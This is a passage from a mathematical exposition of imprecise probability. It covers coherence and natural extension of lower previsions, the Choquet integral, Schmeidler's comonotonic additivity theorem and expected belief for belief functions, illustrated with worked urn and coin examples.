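*Coherence* also requires that a person's other prices do not already justify a higher price for any gamble. Suppose A and B exclude each other, a third outcome is possible, and a person prices bets on A and B at 0.3 each and a bet on "A or B" at 0.5. These prices avoid sure loss, because a measure that gives A and B probability 0.3 each gives their union 0.6. But the first two bets together cost 0.6 and pay exactly what the third pays, so the person is already willing to pay 0.6 for a gamble they priced at 0.5.

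The formal condition allows one term with a minus sign. For all priced gambles X₀, X₁, …, Xₙ and all non-negative stakes,

c₁(X₁ − P(X₁)) + … + cₙ(Xₙ − P(Xₙ)) − c₀(X₀ − P(X₀))

is at least 0 in some world. With the three prices above and all stakes equal to 1, the payoffs cancel and leave −0.6 + 0.5 = −0.1 in every world, so the condition fails. The subtracted term is not a sale that the person has agreed to make. It compares two purchases, and the failure means, in the explanation that *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry* (2008) gives, that the person should be willing to pay strictly more for X₀ than the supposed maximum.

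The two conditions therefore have different justifications. An opponent can take money from the first buyer but not from the second, whose stated prices are only inconsistent with their consequences. Someone who accepts only arguments from guaranteed losses has no reason to insist on coherence. To justify coherence, Walley also assumes that combinations of acceptable transactions are acceptable, and that any transaction better than an acceptable one is acceptable.

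When a lower prevision P is defined on all gambles, or on any collection of gambles closed under addition and scaling, coherence is equivalent to Walley's three axioms. Coherent lower previsions on all gambles are therefore the same functions as lower expectations.

### Natural extension

A few stated prices have consequences for gambles that nobody has priced. Suppose that some amount of cash c, together with non-negative quantities λ₁, …, λₙ of priced gambles, never pays more than X:

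c + λ₁X₁ + … + λₙXₙ ≤ X in every world.

Suppose a package made up of a constant c and non-negative amounts λ₁, …, λₙ of the gambles X₁, …, Xₙ never pays more than X. A person who would buy the package for c + λ₁P(X₁) + … + λₙP(Xₙ) should pay at least as much for X. The *natural extension* of P assigns X the supremum of the prices justified in this way. If P avoids sure loss, this is also the least expected value of X under any probability measure that gives every priced gamble an expected value of at least its price. With finitely many worlds and prices, both descriptions are linear programs, which maximise or minimise a linear quantity under linear constraints. The two programs are duals, so they have the same optimal value.

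Take the single judgement that red has probability 1/3, meaning that a bet on red has 1/3 as both its buying price and its selling price. To find the value of X = (3, 6, 0), the program over measures is:

- minimise 3μ(red) + 6μ(black)
- subject to μ(red) = 1/3, with non-negative weights that sum to 1.

The minimum is 1, at μ(black) = 0. The program over packages chooses an amount of cash c and a number d of bets on red, where a negative d stands for sales:

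- maximise c + d/3
- subject to c + d ≤ 3 (red), c ≤ 6 (black) and c ≤ 0 (yellow).

The maximum is again 1, at c = 0 and d = 3. The second solution proves that X is worth at least 1, because three bets on red cost 1 and never pay more than X. The first solution proves that no higher price follows, because some measure fits the judgement and gives X the value 1. The same judgement gives the whole formula for the urn's lower expectation, because the urn's set consists of exactly the measures with μ(red) = 1/3.

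Natural extension also corrects prices that avoid sure loss but are incoherent. In the example with A and B, it keeps the two prices of 0.3 and raises the price of "A or B" from 0.5 to 0.6. If the prices are coherent, it changes none of them. If they lead to a sure loss, no measure respects them, and the program over packages has no upper limit, because repeating the losing combination justifies any price for any gamble. The first step is therefore to check for a sure loss, which is also a linear programming problem. *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) is about this check.

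Miranda works through a case in which the correction concerns a selling price. A contestant draws a ball from an urn and can win two prizes:

| | Green | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prize (euros) | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Second prize (euros) | 0 | 5,000 | 9,000 |

The contestant would pay up to 5,000 euros for the first prize and 4,000 for the second, and would sell the second for anything above 6,000. Buying the first prize for 5,000 brings a net gain of 5,000, 0 or −5,000 euros, depending on the outcome. Selling the second for 5,000 brings 5,000, 0 or −4,000 in the same outcomes, which is never worse, so the contestant should be willing to sell it for anything above 5,000. A new gamble that pays 2,000, 3,000 or 4,000 euros has a lower value of 2,800, because it always pays at least as much as 2,000 euros in cash plus one fifth of the second prize, which the contestant would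 buy for 800.

The natural extension is the smallest coherent lower prevision that respects the stated prices. A person may well be willing to pay more than it gives for some other gambles, but this would reflect judgements that do not follow from the stated prices.

### When the two prices coincide

If a gamble Y has the same buying and selling price, so that E(Y) = Ē(Y), then the two bounds on E(X + Y) coincide and E(X + Y) = E(X) + E(Y) for every X. In the urn example, a bet on red has the single price 1/3. Adding three such bets to X gives (6, 6, 0), whose lower expectation is 1 + 1 = 2.

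If every gamble has a single price, E is linear and M(E) contains only one measure, since all its measures agree on every gamble. With n worlds, single prices for bets on n − 1 of them are enough. The urn example needs only one more single price, since a single price for a bet on black would fix t.

### Should a person have one price or two?

The theorems show that a person with different buying and selling prices for a gamble can be as consistent as a person with a single price, but not that having two prices is reasonable. Arguments about whether it is reasonable mostly concern evidence.

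One argument for two prices compares a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses with an untested coin of unknown bias. A single probability measure will typically give heads 1/2 for both coins, although the evidence is very different. A set of measures can give heads exactly 1/2 for the tested coin and the interval from 0 to 1 for the other. Defenders of single probabilities reply that their theory also reflects the difference, because a few more tosses would change the probability much more for the untested coin. This is correct, but it does not explain why someone might prefer to bet on the tested coin, because the next toss has the same expectation in both cases.

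A single price makes it harder to suspend judgement. At any given price, a person with a single probability must find at least one side of a bet acceptable, because the two sides have expectations e and −e. Someone with separate buying and selling prices can decline both sides at a price between the two. An argument by Jake Chandler, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, challenges the usual answer that probability 1/2, or more generally an even spread over the possibilities, already expresses suspended judgement. Whether a spread is even depends on how the possibilities are described. For example, an even spread over the time that ice stays in a cloud is not even over the reciprocal of that time, the rate at which the ice falls, though both describe the same thing. The set of all probability measures does not favour one description over the other.

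The philosopher Jon Williamson objects to the betting interpretation that a person may refuse all but extremely favourable bets out of caution, in which case we can infer little about their beliefs from their buying prices. Pricing every gamble at its lowest payoff satisfies all of Walley's axioms, but a person could set those prices out of either complete ignorance or extreme caution. We would learn more about the person by forcing them to name a single price, but, as the philosopher Mark Kaplan objects, someone who names 0.8 because they had to name something may have no reason for choosing 0.8. Williamson's objection counts against identifying beliefs with buying prices, but it has less force against someone who takes the set of measures as basic and derives prices from it.

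Adam Elga's objection uses two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the opposite. Each has lower expectation −10 and upper expectation 15, so a person offered them one after the other may decline both, although together they pay 5 for certain. The gap in superadditivity is wide here, since the two lower expectations add up to −20 but the lower expectation of the combined bet is 5. Elga argued that no decision rule for sets of measures could forbid declining both bets, but others produced rules that do, and he acknowledged this in an erratum. Those rules lead to odd choices in other problems, so how to act on a set of measures remains open, especially when decisions come in sequence.

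Learning raises two further difficulties, dilation and inertia. Roger White imagines a statement S about which a person knows nothing, so that its probability interval is [0, 1]. Someone writes whichever of S and "not S" is true on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side, paints over the marks that show which side is which, and tosses it. Before looking, the person gives heads probability 1/2. If S lands uppermost, the coin has landed heads exactly if S is true, so each measure in the set now gives heads the probability that it gave S. The interval for heads widens to [0, 1], and the same happens if "not S" lands uppermost. This widening is called *dilation*. The observation is irrelevant to heads only under measures that give S probability exactly 1/2, and the others disagree about whether it raises or lowers the probability of heads, so dilation is less absurd than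 it looks if one assumes the observation is irrelevant. Inertia means that a person who starts with the interval [0, 1] for a hypothesis will usually still have it after any amount of ordinary evidence. Walley accepted this as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance, and noted that sets that are only nearly that wide can lead to reasonable conclusions.

De Finetti's betting argument, which appeals to sure loss, has a close counterpart for two prices, but his penalty argument, which appeals to accuracy, so far has no equally simple one. A penalty is *strictly proper* if people expect a lower penalty from stating their own probabilities than from stating any others. The squared penalty has this property for single probabilities. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no real-valued penalty has it for imprecise probabilities. Later authors have proposed weaker requirements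 that some penalties meet.

### Without positive scaling

Positive scaling makes a position ten times as large worth ten times as much. That is doubtful for large holdings, which may be hard to sell without lowering the price, and finance therefore also uses *convex risk measures*, which need not scale. The corresponding expectation functions have the form

E(X) = min over μ of [E_μ(X) + α(μ)],

where α(μ) is a constant attached to the measure μ. If the smallest of the constants is 0, then E(0) = 0.

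For example, attach the constant 0 to the urn with equal numbers of each colour and the constant 1 to the urn without black balls. These measures give X = (3, 6, 0) the expectations 3 and 1, so a units of X are worth the smaller of 3a and a + 1:

| Units of X | Value | Value per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

A small stake has the value given by the more plausible urn. As the stake grows, its value per unit falls towards 1, the ordinary lower expectation of the two measures. Superadditivity also fails, since the values of four separate quarters of X add up to 3, while the value of X is 2. E is still monotone, and adding a constant to X still adds the same constant to E(X). E is *concave* rather than superadditive: for any s between 0 and 1, E(sX + (1 − s)Y) ≥ sE(X) + (1 − s)E(Y).

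The separation argument still works, but the set D of gambles with E(Z) ≥ 0 is now convex without necessarily being a cone. The separating plane therefore need not pass through the origin, and its offset supplies the constant. The smallest constant that works for a measure μ is the supremum of E(Z) − E_μ(Z) over all gambles Z. If E scales, this supremum is either 0 or infinite, because multiplying Z by a large number multiplies any positive difference by the same number. The measures with constant 0 are then exactly those in M(E), so the earlier theorem is a special case. *Williams Coherence and Beyond* (2015) extends one direction of the result to conditional gambles, whose value depends on some event happening. It shows that a lower envelope of expectations with added terms is a convex lower prevision whenever it is finite.

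*Infra-Bayesianism*, a decision theory for agents whose hypotheses may all be false, generalises sets of probability measures. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), each member of the set consists of a probability measure μ, a scale λ ≥ 0 and an offset b ≥ 0, and gives a gamble X the value λE_μ(X) + b. The agent uses the infimum of these values, normalised so that the constants 0 and 1 keep their own values. Other constants need not keep theirs. For example, if one member has scale 1 and offset 0 and the only other has scale 1/2 and offset 1/2, the constant 2 gets the value 1.5.

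When an agent learns something, the offset keeps the expected payoff from the worlds it has ruled out. Suppose an agent holds the gamble (3, 6, 0), gives each colour probability 1/3 and learns that the ball is not red. Ordinary conditioning would discard the red world and rescale the rest. The infra-Bayesian rule first keeps the weights 1/3 and 1/3 on black and yellow and moves the expected payoff from red, 3 × 1/3 = 1, into the offset. The gamble's value is then 2 + 1 = 3, as it was before the observation. This holds for every member of the set, so the least favourable member stays the same, and a plan that looked best in advance does not look worse merely because the agent has learned something. Finally, the rule normalises the whole set again.

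## Capacities: the Choquet integral and comonotonic additivity

A capacity only assigns a number to each event, so an expectation for it has to use those numbers alone. For a probability measure, the sum over worlds and the sum over payoffs both do this, but neither works for capacities in general. The Choquet integral is a third formula that does work for them.

### Expectation in horizontal layers

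Let x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ be the payoffs of a gamble X. For every probability measure μ,

E_μ(X) = x₁ + (x₂ − x₁)μ(X > x₁) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)μ(X > xₙ₋₁).

Halpern and Pucella illustrate this with a bar chart. Each world has a bar whose width is its probability and whose height is its payoff, and the bars stand in order of height. The total area is the expectation. The usual formula adds up the vertical bars, and the new one cuts the same area into horizontal layers. To prove it, write the gamble itself in layers:

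X = x₁ + (x₂ − x₁)·1_{X > x₁} + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)·1_{X > xₙ₋₁}.

In a world where X pays xₖ, the first k − 1 indicators are 1 and the rest are 0, so the steps add up to xₖ. Linearity then gives the formula. With weights (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and the urn gamble X = (3, 6, 0), adding the layers gives 0 + 3 × 5/6 + 3 × 1/2 = 4, and adding the bars gives 1 + 3 + 0 = 4.

The *Choquet integral* of X with respect to a capacity v, written E_v(X), is the same expression with v in place of μ. For the urn's lower probability, it gives

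E_v(3, 6, 0) = 0 + 3·v(red or black) + 3·v(black) = 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 0 = 1,

which is also the lower expectation of X. The upper probability gives 3 × 1 + 3 × 2/3 = 5, the upper expectation.

The sum over worlds, Σ v(w)X(w), fails because the capacities of the single worlds need not add up to 1. In the urn they add up to 1/3. This sum also gives X the value 1, but if every payoff of X goes up by 1, the sum rises to 4/3 instead of 2. The sum over payoffs, Σ x·v(X = x), gives constant payoffs the correct value but is not monotone. It gives (6, 6, 6) the value 6 and (6, 6, 7) the value 6 × 1/3 + 7 × 0 = 2. The layer formula avoids both problems because it only uses nested events. It weights the lowest payoff by v(W) = 1 and each further increase in payoff by the capacity of a smaller event than the one before.

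The Choquet integral is monotone for any capacity. If c is no greater than any payoff of X, then

E_v(X) = c + ∫ v(X > t) dt, with t running from c upwards,

because v(X > t) is constant between neighbouring payoffs. Raising payoffs can only enlarge the events X > t. The layer formula also gives E_v(aX + b) = aE_v(X) + b for a ≥ 0. A negative factor turns the layers upside down, so −E_v(−X) is the Choquet integral of X for the dual capacity, 1 − v(not A).

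In *Aggregate then evaluate*, Van Oosten and Wang (2025) describe the calculation as two steps. The first uses the capacity v to turn the gamble X into a single probability distribution, in which a payoff above x has probability v(X > x). The second takes the ordinary expectation of that distribution. In the urn, X becomes a lottery that pays 3 with probability 1/3 and otherwise nothing. A lower expectation reverses the order by evaluating X under every measure in a set and then combining the results.

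### Comonotonic gambles

The gambles X = (3, 6, 0) and (1, 2, 0) are comonotonic, because both pay most on black and least on yellow. Their values under the urn's lower probability are 1 and 1/3, and their sum (4, 8, 0) has the value 4/3. Comonotonic gambles need not be proportional, as these two are. X is also comonotonic with (5, 5, 1), which has the value 7/3, and their sum (8, 11, 1) has the value 10/3. Additivity fails for X and Y = (3, 0, 6), which are not comonotonic: each has the value 1, but their sum (6, 6, 6) has the value 6.

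A constant gamble is comonotonic with every gamble, so comonotonicity is not transitive. For example, X and Y are each comonotonic with the constant 6 but not with each other.

Economists explain the difference in terms of hedging. Y pays well exactly where X pays badly, so holding both removes the uncertainty. Comonotonic gambles don't hedge each other. Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, based a theory of choice on this distinction. The independence axiom of expected utility theory implies that a person who is indifferent between two options stays indifferent when a third is mixed into both in the same proportion. Someone who values urn gambles by lower expectation values X and Y at 1 each, and so is indifferent between them. Mixing each half and half with Y turns X into a sure payoff of 3 and leaves Y unchanged, still worth 1. This person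 violates independence but can satisfy Schmeidler's weaker axiom, which applies only when the options are comonotonic.

**Comonotonic additivity.** If X and Z are comonotonic, then E_v(X + Z) = E_v(X) + E_v(Z).

To prove this, we group the worlds into blocks A₁, …, Aₘ by the value of X + Z, from lowest to highest. Both gambles are constant within each block, because if X paid more in one world than in another, Z would have to pay less there to keep the sum equal, contradicting comonotonicity. Neither gamble falls from one block to the next, because the other would then have to rise for the sum to rise, which also contradicts comonotonicity. So X, Z and X + Z all have non-decreasing payoffs along the same ordered partition.

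Let Uᵢ be the union of all blocks after Aᵢ. If a gamble T pays t₁ ≤ … ≤ tₘ on the blocks, then

E_v(T) = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁)v(U₁) + … + (tₘ − tₘ₋₁)v(Uₘ₋₁).

Terms with equal neighbouring payoffs are 0, and the remaining terms are exactly the layers of T. The expression is linear in t₁, …, tₘ, and on each block the payoff of X + Z is the sum of the payoffs of X and Z, so the value of X + Z is the sum of the values of X and Z.

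Wakker (1989), in *Comonotonic Additivity for Choquet Integrals*, gives a more explanatory proof. The layers of comonotonic gambles involve only nested events, and on nested events a capacity agrees with some probability measure. With finitely many worlds, we can construct this measure by listing the worlds from best-paying to worst-paying, in an order that suits all the gambles concerned, and giving each world the amount by which v grows when that world is added to those before it. For gambles that rank the urn's colours as X does, the order is black, red, yellow, and the weights are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, which are the probabilities for the urn without black balls. The Choquet integral is thus an ordinary expectation on each family of comonotonic gambles, but the measure changes from one family to another.

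Wakker wrote the note believing that nobody had published a general proof. Schmeidler's 1986 paper had credited one to Claude Dellacherie, but Dellacherie's proof covered only positive functions and assumed that the capacity was continuous. Wakker withdrew the note in 1990 after learning that Schmeidler had proved the general result himself, in a remark after the main theorem.

### Schmeidler's theorem

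The converse is the main result of Schmeidler's 1986 paper. A function E on gambles is the Choquet integral of some capacity if and only if it has three properties:

- E is monotone.
- E(X + Z) = E(X) + E(Z) whenever X and Z are comonotonic.
- E(1) = 1.

The capacity is unique. Choquet integrals have these properties, as shown above. Conversely, if E has these properties, we set v(A) = E(1_A).

1. The gamble 0 is comonotonic with itself, so E(0) = E(0) + E(0) and E(0) = 0. Hence v(∅) = 0, and E(1) = 1 gives v(W) = 1. If A is contained in B, then 1_A ≤ 1_B, and monotonicity gives v(A) ≤ v(B). So v is a capacity.
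2. Every gamble is comonotonic with its own non-negative multiples. This gives E(q·1_A) = q·v(A) for every rational q ≥ 0. For a real a ≥ 0, squeezing a between rational numbers, as in the proof for probability measures, gives E(a·1_A) = a·v(A).
3. Taking A = W shows that E(b) = b for every constant b ≥ 0. The constants b and −b are comonotonic and add up to 0, so E(−b) = −b.
4. Build X up from its layers, starting with the constant x₁. Once the steps up to xₖ are in place, the sum so far is min(X, xₖ). The next layer is a multiple of the indicator of X > xₖ, and on that event min(X, xₖ) already has its highest value. The two gambles are therefore comonotonic, and E is additive on them. Adding all the layers in this way gives E(X) = E_v(X).
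5. Two capacities that differ on an event A give 1_A different values, so only one capacity yields E.

Halpern and Pucella include positive affine homogeneity when they state this theorem, but it follows from the other properties by steps 2 and 3. We can extend the argument from indicators to any X by applying the squeeze to the non-negative gamble X − min X and then adding min X back. It does not extend to negative factors, because X and −X are comonotonic only if X is constant.

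Monotonicity is needed for v to be a capacity. The function 2 max X − min X is comonotonically additive and assigns 1 to the constant 1, but it falls when the lowest payoff rises. It assigns 2 to the indicator of every event other than ∅ and W, so the resulting v is not monotone. The result in the abstract of Schmeidler's paper also covers such cases, because it assumes continuity instead of monotonicity and allows a set function v that need not increase with the event.

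### When the Choquet integral is a lower expectation

If the core of a capacity v is non-empty, we can also value a gamble by its lower expectation over the core. Every measure μ in the core has μ(X > xᵢ) ≥ v(X > xᵢ), so comparing layer by layer gives E_μ(X) ≥ E_v(X). The Choquet integral is therefore never higher than the lower expectation. The two are equal for every gamble if and only if v is 2-monotone.

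Suppose v is 2-monotone. List the worlds as w₁, …, wₙ from the highest payoff of X to the lowest, let Sᵢ contain the first i of them, and let μ(wᵢ) = v(Sᵢ) − v(Sᵢ₋₁). This is the measure from Wakker's argument, so E_μ(X) = E_v(X), and only its membership of the core is in question. Take any event A and any wᵢ in A. The events A ∩ Sᵢ and Sᵢ₋₁ have the union Sᵢ and the intersection A ∩ Sᵢ₋₁, so 2-monotonicity gives

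v(Sᵢ) − v(Sᵢ₋₁) ≥ v(A ∩ Sᵢ) − v(A ∩ Sᵢ₋₁).

The left-hand side is μ(wᵢ). Adding these inequalities over all worlds in A gives μ(A) on the left. On the right everything cancels except v(A), because worlds outside A leave A ∩ Sᵢ unchanged. So μ(A) ≥ v(A) for every A, and μ is in the core.

For the converse, suppose the Choquet integral is a lower expectation and hence superadditive. For any events A and B,

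1_A + 1_B = 1_{A∪B} + 1_{A∩B}.

The two indicators on the right are comonotonic because A ∩ B ⊆ A ∪ B, so the Choquet integral of their sum is v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B). This is at least v(A) + v(B) by superadditivity, so v is 2-monotone. The argument uses only the superadditivity of E_v, so a Choquet integral is superadditive exactly when its capacity is 2-monotone.

Lloyd Shapley studied the measures μ on finite sets in cooperative game theory, where v(A) is what a coalition A can secure for itself. Hattori (2025), in *Choquet integration with submodular function on measurable space with sigma-algebra generating chain*, extends the representation to many infinite spaces. Hattori uses *submodular* set functions, which satisfy the reverse of the 2-monotone inequality, and obtains a supremum over measures instead of a minimum. Taking the dual set function converts one result into the other.

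Two fair coins give an example of a lower probability that is not 2-monotone. The coins may be linked in any way, from always matching to never matching, and the set contains a measure for each possibility. Let A be the event that the first coin lands heads and B the event that the second does. Each event has probability 1/2 under every measure in the set, so its lower probability is also 1/2. The lower probability of A ∩ B is 0, because the coins may never match, and the lower probability of A ∪ B is 1/2, because they may always match. 2-monotonicity would require 1/2 + 0 ≥ 1/2 + 1/2, which is false.

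Now consider a gamble that pays 1 for each head. Its expectation is 1 however the coins are linked, and this holds throughout the core, since every measure there must give each coin probability 1/2. The Choquet integral gives it

v(at least one head) + v(two heads) = 1/2 + 0 = 1/2.

Its Choquet integral with respect to the dual capacity is 3/2. The lower probabilities alone still determine the exact value, as the minimum expectation over the core, but the layer formula does not give that value.

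Such an example needs at least four worlds, because every lower probability on three worlds is 2-monotone. The only nontrivial case is a pair of events {a, b} and {b, c}. Some measure μ in the closure of the set gives b its lower probability, so v(b) = μ(a, b) + μ(b, c) − 1 ≥ v(a, b) + v(b, c) − 1, as 2-monotonicity requires.

Even with three worlds, however, a lower expectation need not be a Choquet integral. Halpern and Pucella consider a set of three measures. The first gives world 1 the weight 0, world 2 the weight 3/8 and world 3 the weight 5/8. Moving every weight one world along, with the last returning to world 1, produces the second measure, (5/8, 0, 3/8), and repeating the move produces the third, (3/8, 5/8, 0). The lower probability of each world is 0, and that of each pair is 3/8. The gamble (1, 2, 3) has lower expectation 13/8, but its Choquet integral with respect to the lower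 probability is 1 + 3/8 + 0 = 11/8. Adding the measure (5/8, 3/8, 0) to the set changes no lower probability, but reduces the lower expectation to 11/8.

The original set's lower expectation fails comonotonic additivity. The gamble is the sum of the constant 1, a bet on {2, 3} and a bet on {3}, which are all comonotonic. The second measure is the least favourable for the bet on {2, 3} and the third is the least favourable for the bet on {3}, so no measure in the set is the least favourable for both. Comonotonic additivity therefore requires more of a set of measures than coherence does. A person can have good reason to hold a set without the fourth measure, and Walley's axioms allow it.

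### A capacity with an empty core

Halpern and Pucella state correctly that the Choquet integral of a belief function equals the lower expectation over its core. They add that Schmeidler proved the same for arbitrary capacities, which they call non-additive probabilities. But the equality does not hold for every capacity, as the coins show. The theorem in the abstract of Schmeidler's 1986 paper is about comonotonic additivity and does not involve the core. The abstract of his 1989 paper is about preferences that satisfy comonotonic independence, and it does not state the equality either. The mistake does not affect Halpern and Pucella's characterisation, because belief functions are 2-monotone.

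The midrange, (min X + max X)/2, is a more extreme counterexample, because its capacity has no core at all. On three worlds, let v give 1/2 to every event except ∅ and W. Every layer above the lowest payoff then has weight 1/2, so

E_v(X) = min X + (max X − min X)/2.

A measure in the core would have to give each of the three worlds at least 1/2, which is impossible. The core is therefore empty, so the Choquet integral cannot equal a lower expectation over it.

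No other set of measures could replace the core, because the midrange is neither superadditive nor subadditive:

| First gamble | Second gamble | Sum of the two midranges | Midrange of the combined gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 3/2 |

The median of three payoffs, which is also neither superadditive nor subadditive, is another Choquet integral whose capacity has an empty core.

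If midranges are used as buying prices, bets on the three worlds cost 1/2 each, so a person who buys all three pays 1.50 and is certain to get back only 1. Choquet integrals used as buying prices avoid sure loss exactly when the core is non-empty. A measure in the core gives every gamble an expectation at least as high as its price. Conversely, if the prices avoid sure loss, such a measure exists, and its values on indicators put it in the core. Coherence also requires 2-monotonicity, because coherent prices are superadditive. In the example with the linked coins, the prices avoid sure loss but are incoherent, because a person would pay 1/2 for each of two bets, one on each coin, but only 1/2 for both together.

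In *Put-Call Parities, absence of arbitrage opportunities and non-linear pricing rules*, Bastianello, Chateauneuf and Cornet (2022) prove a similar result for a dealer's selling prices. Choquet prices of this kind allow no arbitrage exactly when some additive measure lies below the capacity.

### Additivity on fewer or different pairs

Step 4 of the proof of Schmeidler's theorem splits a gamble X at a level c into min(X, c) and the excess over c. Cutting X = (3, 6, 0) at 3 gives (3, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 0). Couceiro and Marichal (2010), in *Axiomatizations of Lovász extensions of pseudo-Boolean functions*, prove that additivity for these cuts alone, at every real c, is equivalent to comonotonic additivity. Repeated cuts split a gamble into its layers. Cutting (a + b)·1_A at height a, for positive a and b, shows that the value of a layer is additive in its height. Two comonotonic gambles have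 layers over the same nested events, so their values add up layer by layer. The equivalence does not need monotonicity, which is needed only to make the values proportional to the heights and to make v a capacity.

Finance has a condition that looks different but has the same effect. A call option on X with strike price k pays the excess of X over k, and a put option pays the shortfall below k. Buying the call, selling the put and holding k in cash reproduces X. *Put-call parity* requires the values to match:

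E(X) = E(call) + E(−put) + E(k).

For the urn gamble X and k = 3, the call is (0, 3, 0) and the put is (0, 0, 3). Under the lower probability, the right-hand side is 0 − 2 + 3 = 1, which equals the left-hand side. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci showed that parity, monotonicity and additivity for constants characterise Choquet integrals, up to a constant factor. Bastianello and colleagues later proved that additivity for constants is redundant.

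Buying the call, selling X and holding k in cash also reproduces the put. For a linear E this rearrangement makes no difference, but in the urn the put is worth 0 and the three parts are worth 0 − 5 + 3 = −2. Bastianello and colleagues show that requiring these two values always to be equal is equivalent to requiring the first parity and equal buying and selling prices. Together with monotonicity, this second parity characterises the Choquet integrals of capacities with v(A) + v(not A) = v(W). The midrange and the median satisfy it, so this stronger parity does not imply that E is linear either.

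They also characterise the *Šipoš integral*, which applies the Choquet integral separately to gains and losses and subtracts the second result from the first. Under the urn's lower probability, (0, 3, −3) has gain part (0, 3, 0) and loss part (0, 0, 3). Both have Choquet integral 0, so the Šipoš integral of (0, 3, −3) is 0, whereas its Choquet integral is −3 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 0 = −2. A monotone function is a Šipoš integral, again up to a constant factor, exactly when its buying and selling prices are equal and it is additive for cuts at non-negative levels. Requiring additivity for cuts at negative levels too would leave only Choquet integrals. As a pricing rule, the Šipoš integral is free of arbitrage only if it is linear.

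Requiring additivity on more pairs than the comonotonic ones leaves fewer possible capacities. Huang (2026), in *Partial comonotonicity and distortion riskmetrics*, considers Choquet integrals for set functions of the form h(P(A)), where P is a known probability measure. One of them is *Expected Shortfall*, which measures the risk of a portfolio by its average loss in the worst cases. With ten equally likely scenarios, Expected Shortfall at level 0.8 is the average of the two largest losses. Suppose one investment loses 10 and 6 in the first two scenarios, another loses 4 and 8 in the same two, and neither loses more than 3 in any other. The investments are not comonotonic, since they rank the first two scenarios in opposite orders. But their Expected Shortfalls, 8 and 6, still add up to that of the combined portfolio, 14.

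The values add up because both investments have their worst outcomes in the same event of probability 0.2, and the order of the losses within that event does not affect an average. Huang proves that a functional of this family is additive for all pairs that share such an event if and only if h is linear from 0 to 0.2 and from 0.2 to 1. With h(1) = 1, this leaves only the mean, Expected Shortfall and weighted combinations of the two. If the pairs must share a worst event at more levels, additivity holds for more functions h. If they must share one at every level, they are comonotonic, and every functional in the family is additive for them.

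Two gambles are *anticomonotonic* if they never both have a strictly higher value in one world than in another, as with X and Y in the urn. Principi, Wakker and Wang (2023) show in *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* that additivity for such pairs implies additivity for all pairs. They had expected that it might give another route to Choquet integrals.

If E is additive on anticomonotonic pairs, then E(−X) = −E(X), because X and −X are anticomonotonic. If X and Z are comonotonic, then X + Z and −Z are anticomonotonic and add up to X. Hence E(X) = E(X + Z) − E(Z), which is comonotonic additivity. If E is also monotone with E(1) = 1, then by Schmeidler's theorem it is the Choquet integral with respect to a capacity v. The indicators of disjoint events are anticomonotonic, so v is additive, and E is the expectation with respect to a probability measure.

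Principi and colleagues conclude that the case for or against full additivity depends only on gambles that hedge each other, such as X and Y. They also find that de Finetti's betting argument still yields a probability measure when the opponent may combine only bets that hedge each other.

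## Belief functions: adding the inclusion-exclusion inequality

Belief functions are 2-monotone capacities, so their Choquet integrals are also lower expectations. They have a mass function as well, which gives a third formula for their expectation and explains the property that distinguishes them from other capacities.

### Three formulas for expected belief

Let Bel be a belief function with mass function m. Its expectation E_Bel(X), or *expected belief*, has three equivalent definitions:

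- the lower expectation of X over the core of Bel, which Dempster used in 1967
- the Choquet integral of X with respect to Bel
- Σ m(U)·min_U X, summed over all non-empty events U, where min_U X is the lowest payoff of X in U.

For the urn gamble X = (3, 6, 0), the first two formulas give 1, as the previous section showed. The third multiplies the urn's masses, 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {black, yellow}, by the lowest payoff on each set. That payoff is 3 on {red} and the lower of 6 and 0 on {black, yellow}, so the third formula also gives 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 0 = 1.

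The second and third formulas agree because the Choquet integral is linear in the capacity. Suppose all the mass is on one event U, so that Bel(A) is 1 if A contains U and 0 otherwise. The layer formula then includes each step in the value of X as long as X exceeds the previous level everywhere in U, so it gives min_U X. Any other belief function is a weighted average of such functions, with the masses as weights, so its Choquet integral is the same weighted average of the minima.

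The first and second formulas agree for every 2-monotone capacity. For a belief function, Halpern and Pucella use the masses to construct the measure in the core that gives X its lowest expectation. They assign the mass of each event U to a world in U where X is smallest. This measure has expectation Σ m(U)·min_U X, and it is in the core because the mass of every event contained in A goes to a world in A.

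### The inequality for gambles

Write X ∨ Y for the gamble that pays the larger of the two payoffs in each world, and X ∧ Y for the one that pays the smaller. For two gambles, the inclusion-exclusion inequality is

E(X ∨ Y) ≥ E(X) + E(Y) − E(X ∧ Y).

For three gambles it is

E(X ∨ Y ∨ Z) ≥ E(X) + E(Y) + E(Z) − E(X ∧ Y) − E(X ∧ Z) − E(Y ∧ Z) + E(X ∧ Y ∧ Z),

and for n gambles the right-hand side continues in the same way. If the gambles are indicators, the maximum is the indicator of the union and the minimum is the indicator of the intersection, so the inequality becomes the one that defines belief functions. In the urn, X = (3, 6, 0) and Y = (3, 0, 6) have the maximum (3, 6, 6), worth 5, and the minimum (3, 0, 0), worth 1. The inequality reads 5 ≥ 1 + 1 − 1.

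Expected belief satisfies the inequality above because the lowest payoffs in each event U satisfy it, and averaging them with non-negative masses preserves it. For ordinary numbers, the inequality is an equation. For example, max(x, y) = x + y − min(x, y), and the formula for three numbers has the same pattern. We can apply this equation to the lowest payoffs of the gambles in U. The lowest payoff of X ∧ Y in U is the smaller of the two lowest payoffs, so the terms on the right match exactly. The lowest payoff of X ∨ Y is at least the larger of the two, and can exceed it because X and Y may be lowest in different worlds. In {black, yellow}, for example, X and Y both have lowest payoff 0, but X ∨ Y pays 6 on either colour.

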